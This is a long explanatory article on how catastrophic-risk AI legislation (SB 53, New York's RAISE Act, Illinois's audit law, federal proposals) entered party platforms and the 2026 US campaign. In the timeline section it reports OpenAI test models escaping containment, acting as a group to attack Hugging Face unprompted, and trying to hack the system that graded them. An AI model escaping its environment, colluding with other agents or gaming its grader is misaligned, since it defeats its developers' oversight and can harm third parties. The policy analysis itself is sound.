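# AI Regulation as an Election Issue: How Proposals Against Catastrophic AI Risk Enter Party Platforms

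## What a catastrophic-risk AI bill is, and how a party adopts a policy

A catastrophic-risk AI bill is a proposed law to stop the most capable artificial intelligence systems from causing or enabling mass death, very large damage or a lasting loss of human control. Such bills are a small part of AI legislation, most of which deals with issues such as deepfakes, privacy and children's use of chatbots. California's legislature passed an early and much-disputed one, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed a narrower successor, SB 53. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and members of Congress have proposed federal versions that range from modest duties to an outright ban on some systems. These proposals became a campaign issue in 2026. What it means for a party to "support AI safety" depends on what the proposal would require and how far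 the party has committed itself to it.

### How the law defines catastrophic risk and frontier models

Lawmakers in other states had available the definitions in SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, contains the full text. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or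 evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes job losses, discrimination, and harm that builds up through thousands of small incidents. Legislators also exempted information that anyone could already find in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis members had at a late hearing on the bill. The threshold for harm is fairly low. A chemical attack that badly injures 51 people meets it, as would human extinction, so people with very different fears can back the same bill.

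"Frontier model" loosely means one of the most capable general AI models of its time. A law needs a more precise definition, and California's is based on computing power. It starts with foundation models, which are trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or elementary steps of arithmetic, including those in later rounds of training. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to these companies. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold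 at $100 million.

Computing power measures what went into a model and is only an indirect guide to what the model can do. If developers learn to train more efficiently, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. The act therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions. Among other things, the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. The department cannot change the definitions itself. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but amendments removed that power,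 so a new threshold requires a new vote of the legislature.

### The regulatory tools, from weakest to strongest

The mildest requirement is that a developer publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and then follow it. SB 53 requires this and enforces it with civil penalties. The company decides what the plan contains, since the bill, in the committee's words, "does not prescribe any particular standards".

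Incident reports give the state information after something has gone wrong. A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that companies design the safeguards because they hold much of the technical expertise, while the government gathers evidence to write better rules later. The laws of California, New York and Illinois all rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according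 to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington.

In an outside audit, someone other than the developer checks the developer's work. The Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 requires yearly independent audits of large AI companies, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported. California's legislators had planned audits from 2030 but dropped them from SB 53 to meet opponents' objections. An audit's value depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor measures a company only against the company's own plan, a company can pass easily by committing to little. In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended that the state instead set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, as announced in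 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Laws on testing before release take two forms, which campaign language tends to blur. The weaker form requires developers to run tests but lets them decide whether to release the model. The stronger form lets the government block the release, which makes the test something like a license. In September 2026, Senate negotiators from both parties were working on a bill of the stronger kind. According to Stan (2026), who relayed a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The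 text had not yet been published, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

A power to pause applies to models that are already running. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The California recommendations include a similar shutdown power for the state, along with a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would restrict what a company does inside its own laboratory, before it has a product to withdraw.

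The strongest tool is a ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond human ability. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks as superintelligence. Including systems that only match human performance sets the threshold well below the usual meaning of the word and could bring far more systems under the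 ban.

Enacted law in the United States falls near the bottom of this range. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign measures by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that modest bills mirroring existing industry practice had become law, while the most pro-regulatory ones had failed to gain traction. The comparison stops at June 2026, so it omits the federal proposals of that summer and autumn.

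A federal bill can also determine which government makes the rules, through preemption, which means overriding or forbidding state laws on the same subject. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A candidate who calls for "one national standard" may want stricter rules than California's or hardly any rules at all. The only way to tell is to read the text that would replace the state laws.

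### Platforms and resolutions in the United States

A national party's platform is the policy statement it adopts every four years at the convention that nominates its presidential candidate. Each commitment in the platform is called a plank. In the Democratic Party, a platform committee writes the platform and convention delegates vote to approve or amend it, according to Ballotpedia's *The Democratic Party Platform and DNC Platform Committees, 2016*.

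Anyone who wants a plank on AI has the best chance at the drafting stage, when a few appointees write the text. The 2016 Democratic platform shows this. Hillary Clinton named six of the drafting committee's 15 members, her rival Sanders five and the party's chairwoman four, according to Fortune's *Despite What Bernie Sanders Says, the Democratic Party Platform Doesn't Matter* (2016). The committee heard from the public and approved a draft in St. Louis. The draft then went to the full platform committee of 187 members in Orlando and finally to the convention in Philadelphia, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Democratic National Convention chief talks about putting together party platform*.

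By the time delegates vote on a platform, there may be little left to decide. In 2024 the Democrats' platform committee approved its text on July 16, five days before Joe Biden left the race (Ballotpedia, *The Democratic Party Platform, 2024*). Delegates adopted it in August with its references to Biden's "second term" still in place. WHYY's *Democrats approve a platform that mentions Biden's 'second term'* (2024) called the vote largely ceremonial. ABC News' *Days before convention, Democrats haven't updated their party platform* noted complaints from Democrats that the Republicans had been less than open about approving their own 16-page platform that year, and had brought it closer to Donald Trump's positions on abortion and other issues.

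Elected officials are not obliged to follow their party's platform. "I've never read the platform," Representative Mike Capuano of Massachusetts told Fortune in 2016, and Barney Frank, who had helped write the 2012 platform, said he did not remember what was in it. A plank is better evidence of what the party's activists and its nominee could agree on than of how the party's members of Congress will vote.

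The parties don't write new national platforms for midterm elections, so neither wrote one in 2026. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* names one partial exception, the 1994 Contract with America, a list of bills that Republican House candidates promised to bring to a vote. Many state parties adopt a platform every two years, including 2026, usually at a convention of delegates. State and national parties can also pass resolutions, which are short statements on a single subject that a convention or governing committee votes on. A resolution is easy to pass and easy to forget, but it can address a new subject years before the next national platform.

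### Manifestos in parliamentary systems

In a parliamentary democracy, the equivalent document is the manifesto, the program a party campaigns on. It carries more weight than a platform because a party that wins a majority controls both the government and the legislature, and cannot blame a separately elected president for broken promises.

Britain's Labour Party has unusually explicit rules for writing a manifesto, set out in Clause V of its *Rule Book 2025* (2025). A proposal enters the party's standing program only if the annual conference adopts it by at least two-thirds of the votes. Before a general election, a joint meeting chooses which items from that program go into the manifesto, so winning at conference doesn't guarantee a proposal a place in it. When Labour is in government, the meeting brings together the cabinet, the party's National Executive Committee, backbench members of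 Parliament, the Scottish and Welsh leaders, trade unionists and a few others. It can also decide the party's position on major election issues that the manifesto doesn't cover.

In practice, the leader has further advantages. The leader's team usually writes the first draft, so key decisions are made before the meeting, according to Gallacher's blog post *How Labour Makes Policy* (2020). The leader also chairs the meeting (LabourList, *How Labour's 'Clause V' manifesto meeting works*, 2019). In 2024 those attending handed in their electronic devices, received numbered copies of the text and had two hours to read it before going through it section by section. The party's left later complained that the leadership had vetoed policies, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour Manifesto Finalised But Left-Wing Angry About Leadership's Policy Vetos* (2024). For someone trying to get AI regulation into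 a Labour manifesto, a handful of the leader's advisers probably matter more than several hundred conference delegates.

### Five levels of adoption

People may say a party "backs" a policy when the evidence is anything from one candidate's website to a bill the government has introduced. Five levels of support distinguish these cases. The example here is an invented proposal, the test-first rule, under which no company may release a frontier model until a government-approved laboratory has tested its ability to help make biological weapons.

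| Level | Who is committed | Evidence that would count | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate's pledge | One politician | A Senate candidate puts the rule on her website, or a sitting member introduces it as a bill | She tells a rally that AI worries her |
| 2. Caucus or leadership agenda | A party's legislators as a group, or their leaders | House leaders list the rule among the bills they will bring to a vote if they win a majority | Twenty of the party's members co-sponsor a bill |
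| 3. Party resolution | A party committee or convention, on one subject | A state party's central committee votes for a resolution that calls for the rule | An activist submits a resolution and nobody votes on it |
| 4. Adopted platform or manifesto text | The party, through its formal procedure | The convention adopts a platform with the rule in it | The platform favors "safe and responsible AI", or the rule appears only in a draft |
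| 5. Government program | A party in office | A coalition agreement includes the rule, or the government introduces it as its own bill | A minister says the idea deserves study |

The levels are ordered by how much of the party has committed itself, not by the strength of the proposal or its chance of becoming law. The Sanders-Casar bill contains the strongest tool of all but is at the first level because it commits only its sponsors. The outline for bipartisan AI safety legislation that three House members published on November 19, 2026, is also at the first level (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A proposal can also skip levels. Newsom's recommendations are part of a government program in one state, and they didn't need a party convention vote.

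Whether a party moves from one level to the next depends partly on voters. Salience is how much an issue affects a voter's choice, which is separate from the voter's opinion on it. Someone can favor the test-first rule and still vote based on grocery prices. Issue ownership is voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than its rivals, which gives that party a reason to raise the issue and the others a reason to avoid it. Money also matters. In American campaigns, much of it comes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A super PAC can advertise for or against anyone who makes a pledge on AI, so even the first level may be politically risky.

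## How frontier AI risk entered the 2026 American campaign

### The Biden order and the SB 1047 veto

President Joe Biden imposed the first federal duties aimed at frontier models in an executive order he signed on October 30, 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations did not need permission to release it, but they had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how they protected the model from theft, and what their safety tests had found.

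Any president can revoke an executive order. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. He didn't issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In the meantime, people who wanted binding rules on catastrophic risk had to seek them from the states.

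California had already tried to go further than Biden. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, covered models that passed the same 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down completely. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violations led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill caused more division among Democrats and within the AI industry than between the two parties. Nancy Pelosi, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic, which had won many of the amendments it asked for, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

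Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict rules to large models even when they did something trivial, while exempting small models that made critical decisions. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

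Newsom's objection about size looks less decisive because he later signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold. That law dropped the shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophic harm, two of the provisions companies had fought hardest. The veto therefore moved California's approach from telling developers what precautions to take toward making them publish their own.

### The attempts to bar state AI laws

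In 2025 the dispute shifted to whether states should regulate AI at all. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending package, and the House passed it in May. Supporters of the moratorium wanted a single national approach and feared that state rules would help China. They chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

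Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, tied it to federal broadband money to make it fit the budget rules. He then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and performers, but she soon withdrew. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

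Senators supported state AI laws less than the margin suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, those who favored a moratorium had little to gain by voting to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Two months later he was saying publicly that the idea could still advance. Much of the Republican opposition was about children's safety, musicians' control over their voices and states' rights, and catastrophic risk was a minor theme. Still, the vote showed that Republicans would not reliably follow the White House on this subject.

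The White House next tried to add the ban to the annual defense bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. When that failed, Trump signed an order on December 11, 2025, telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Representative Lori Trahan recounts this sequence in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). She is a Democrat making her party's case, but the sequence isn't in dispute. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so government lawyers would have to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Politically, the order made Trump personally the opponent of laws that governors in both parties had signed.

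The failures also seem to have forced supporters of preemption to concede more. Trahan and Obernolte's House draft, released on June 4, 2026, would override state laws for three years, but only those on the development of AI models, a much narrower range than the 2025 moratorium covered. In return, frontier developers would have to disclose information about their models and be audited by outside organizations designated by the government, according to a summary by ML Strategies, a Washington consulting firm.

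### The warnings of spring and summer 2026

The administration's policy began to change in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, posed serious cybersecurity risks. The announcement began a process that led to Trump's June executive order and then to a voluntary framework for the developers of the most capable models, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Tech Policy Press's review of July's news (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a step beyond voluntary measures, an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with input from industry. Less than two months later, Trump called the danger a hoax.

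AI companies were meanwhile starting to talk about slowing down. In early June, OpenAI published a report arguing that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace of innovation. A day later, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The following week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and said the government should have the power to stop dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

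In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their confined environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the models acted as a group, and nobody had told them to attack the site. The attack was a documented case of what people had warned about for years, that AI systems might work together against their developers' wishes.

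On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

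### September 2026, day by day

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, publicly quit the AI industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered the more careful of the two. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). His post reported no new incident, but it was alarming because he had worked at these companies and was describing what his colleagues believed.

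By Friday, September 11, alarm about AI had reached at least one close Senate race. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee in Michigan, told a town hall that AI was keeping him up at night and called it an existential risk. "We need to all hit pause," he said (Colvin, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, Associated Press, 2026). He wanted to halt frontier research and create a new regulatory agency.

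On Saturday, September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack, in which, by his account, the agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack had come nowhere near that scale.

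Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose that companies stop training models. Anthropic immediately committed to only one step, giving a team of such evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The next step was for companies in democratic countries to adopt common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, parts of which would need government support to be legal. The last step was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

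Altman backed him over the weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He asked the government for help with international coordination. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described the call as gaining support among the heads of the largest AI companies. Their requests differed, though. ABC News listed Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, among those who wanted more government oversight, which a person can support without wanting slower progress.

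Trump first responded on Sunday, September 13, in fairly mild remarks to reporters in Ireland. He acknowledged a need for some regulation without saying what kind, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to the Associated Press story *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Former president Obama was by then pressing his party to campaign on the subject, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was running for reelection, was already doing so. At a rally that weekend, Ossoff said a capable president would send inspectors into AI laboratories, demand legislation and lead the world toward a treaty.

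On Monday, September 14, Trump dropped the concession. In a series of social media posts, he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), published by Axios, reports that he put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. That day he also phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang agreed that there was too much alarm.

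Trump claimed that a president's case-by-case judgment could replace general rules, not that the government should leave AI companies alone. He boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News noted that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models.

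He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. One possible answer, which Axios had described in July, is that a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so companies that want to slow down need someone to make them all do it. A less flattering answer is that large companies may want rules that hurt smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that critics accuse Anthropic of this.

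Not all Republicans followed Trump. On the same Monday, Mike Rogers, El-Sayed's Republican opponent in Michigan, wrote that "we must slow down development of AI" so the government could catch up and add stricter protections. That evening Barack Obama endorsed a slowdown and stronger rules, and said AI's potential impact was "not overhyped", according to Hindustan Times' *Obama backs AI slowdown as Trump rejects tighter guardrails* (2026).

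Kamala Harris, the Democratic nominee in 2024, called for action either that night or early the next morning. Shalev (2026), in *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for*, dates her statement and Obama's to Tuesday morning, but Obama's was already in the news on Monday night. By October 14 she was proposing a federal body to oversee AI and a treaty to regulate its development, according to KFBK News Radio's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026). She wanted the United States and China to cooperate despite their rivalry, and warned that time to agree on standards was running out. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so in practice hers would have needed Republican votes.

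**Tuesday, September 15, to Friday, September 18.** In an unusual alliance, Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, shared a stage in Washington on Tuesday to push for curbs on AI. Joe Manchin, a former senator from West Virginia, asked Trump to freeze all stock offerings by AI companies until Congress passed a law, according to Shalev. On Thursday Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania called for federal rules requiring independent oversight and more transparency. On Friday Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies and "kill switches". Shapiro and Newsom were both likely presidential candidates, and both conceded that a state had limited power over a global technology.

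AI also stayed on the administration's agenda after Trump's posts. Officials expected AI governance to come up when he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington the following week, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). On September 29, Trump signed another executive order on AI.

### Events in AI and the election calendar

David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with election season and with competition from open-source AI. Basu reported that this story was already spreading in Silicon Valley before Trump took it up.

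There was some public coordination. Employees of rival companies signed the same petition, which OpenAI helped write. Anthropic also had a stake in the election through a super PAC network it backs. But the order of events makes it hard to believe that the scare was invented for the midterms. The administration had responded to Mythos in the spring. Both of Amodei's stated reasons date from the summer, and one was a failure by OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had disclosed even though this somewhat hurt its reputation. Amodei had also been asking Congress for AI regulation since 2023, when no federal election was close.

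The election calendar better explains what politicians did with the warnings. Obama's advice to Democrats was explicitly about campaigning. Colvin described potential presidential candidates rushing to show they took the danger seriously, and Democrats sensing "a political opening" before the midterms and the next presidential race. Without an approaching election, Ossoff would have had no rally at which to call for inspectors, and Newsom and Shapiro might have moved more slowly.

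Without the summer's events, AI might have stayed in the background of the campaign. Earlier in the year, Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expected it to be "background music" in 2026, feeding worries about electricity bills and jobs, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. That was still true of many local races in September. At a rally in a competitive New York district on September 16, two days after Trump's posts, the crowd cheered when the Democratic candidate Cait Conley promised to ban data centers. She did not directly mention the technology's wider risks. The election alone would probably have made data centers an issue, but warnings of catastrophe would not have entered the campaign without Mythos, Hugging Face and the people who quit or spoke out.

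The two causes can't be separated for some of the main decisions. Rogers was reacting to Amodei's essay, but he was also in a tight race against an opponent who had called for a pause three days earlier. Trump had opposed most AI regulation since returning to office, yet between Sunday and Monday he went from accepting some guardrails to mocking the idea. He may have been reacting to Amodei and Altman, to the Democrats who had begun to use their warnings against him, or to the fall in AI stocks that Monday morning. Amodei's stated reasons don't fully explain why he published about seven weeks before an election rather than in August, when he already knew of the Hugging Face attack.

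On November 3, 2026, Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate. Trahan took the result as a demand for AI rules, though voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party.

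## The case for binding safety duties on the largest AI developers

Trahan is one of several lawmakers who would require the developers of the most capable models, a handful of companies, to plan for catastrophic risks, report dangerous incidents and open their work to outside checks. Their proposals would leave nearly everyone else in AI alone. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, argued for such rules in California. Alex Bores, a former engineer at the software company Palantir, did the same in the New York State Assembly, where he championed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. His later run for Congress made him the first target of an AI industry super PAC. Obernolte also supports such duties and wants a single federal standard to replace the states' rules. Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly backed the Illinois law, according to Particle News' *Illinois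 Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

### Why supporters want legal duties

A company that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers and investors to a rival that skips them. If the rival's model then causes a disaster, most of the victims will be people who had no part in the decision. Every company therefore has a reason to skimp on safety, even if all of them would rather be careful. A law that binds them all takes away the reward for skipping the tests. Amodei and Altman made a version of this argument in September when they asked for the government's help.

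The largest developers already publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. California's legislators acknowledged this in the findings of SB 53, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". A company can also abandon a voluntary plan as soon as it becomes expensive. Trahan writes that Americans "are done letting AI companies set the rules and grade their own homework". SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the plans they publish.

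Supporters argue that the cost is low because so few companies have to pay it. In a statement included in a California Legislature analysis, Wiener said his bill "only focuses on well-resourced AI companies at the frontier of AI development", which were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their best models. An auditor's fee and a few more reports are minor expenses by comparison. Trahan adds that California's law has been in force since January 2026 and that many of the world's top AI companies are still there. This is weak evidence, since less than a year has passed and companies have many reasons to stay in California. The argument that the bill covers only well-resourced companies is better, but it addresses only the cost of compliance. If an auditor's findings delayed a major release by two months, the delay could cost far more than the audit.

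Bores denies that regulation has to slow innovation. He told NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that his concerns about AI were "not a call to throw the baby out with the bathwater". He described his opponents as people who think no one should regulate AI, though the super PAC opposing him calls for a "clear, consistent national framework". Obernolte's argument is closer to the super PAC's. When he introduced his bill with Trahan, he said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

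### The three state laws

All three states use the same definitions of catastrophic risk, frontier model and large frontier developer. They also share the same central requirement, that large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it weighs the results before releasing the model. It must also explain how the company secures unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards.

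When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much it involved outside evaluators. Usually every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Models can be dangerous before any customer sees them, as the Hugging Face attack showed. A company may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why.

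New York's law resembles California's because Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes. She signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreed amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the text with California's, including the test for which companies the law covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original act covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

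The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from SB 53 in a few ways. It creates an office, funded by the large developers, inside the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York can tighten some duties without another vote by the legislature. Large developers must also register with the office and name their main owners.

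The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly outside audit. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has departed from the requirements, and how well its internal controls work. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

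| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Same | Same |
| What they publish | Safety framework; report with each new model | Same, with a framework "in detail" | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
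| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
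| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The fines in all three laws apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish a basic report on it and disclose critical incidents, but it can't be fined under these laws for failing to do so.

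Lawyers disagree about whether these laws amount to a common standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of "an emerging patchwork". *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) concludes that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", since frontier developers operate in those states and nationwide. On catastrophic risk, the second reading fits the texts better, because a company that met Illinois's audit requirement and the 72-hour deadline, and registered where it had to, would have done most of what the other two states require. A developer could hardly avoid all three states, which lawmakers estimate make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

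### How the outside audit came back

Audit requirements like the one in the Illinois law had failed several times before. One failed with California's SB 1047. The state's legislators later delayed the start of the audit requirement in SB 53 to 2030, to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, but then dropped it from the bill. New York's bill also required third-party auditors as introduced, but an amendment removed the requirement, according to MultiState.

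Illinois legislators started from California's text and restored the audit requirement, with audits beginning two years earlier than California had planned. The arguments over definitions and thresholds were largely settled by then, which probably made it easier to add one demanding provision. Support from two leading developers must also have helped. In California, TechNet and other trade groups had opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, even after legislators removed the audits, according to the committee's later analysis. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, argued for acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" in the Illinois Senate Democrats' statement *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

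The audit requirement soon reached Congress. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft shortly after the Illinois bill passed. The audit clause in their July bill matches the Illinois one almost word for word. Both require the lead auditor's signature and a list of the people who took part in the audit.

### The FRONTIER Act

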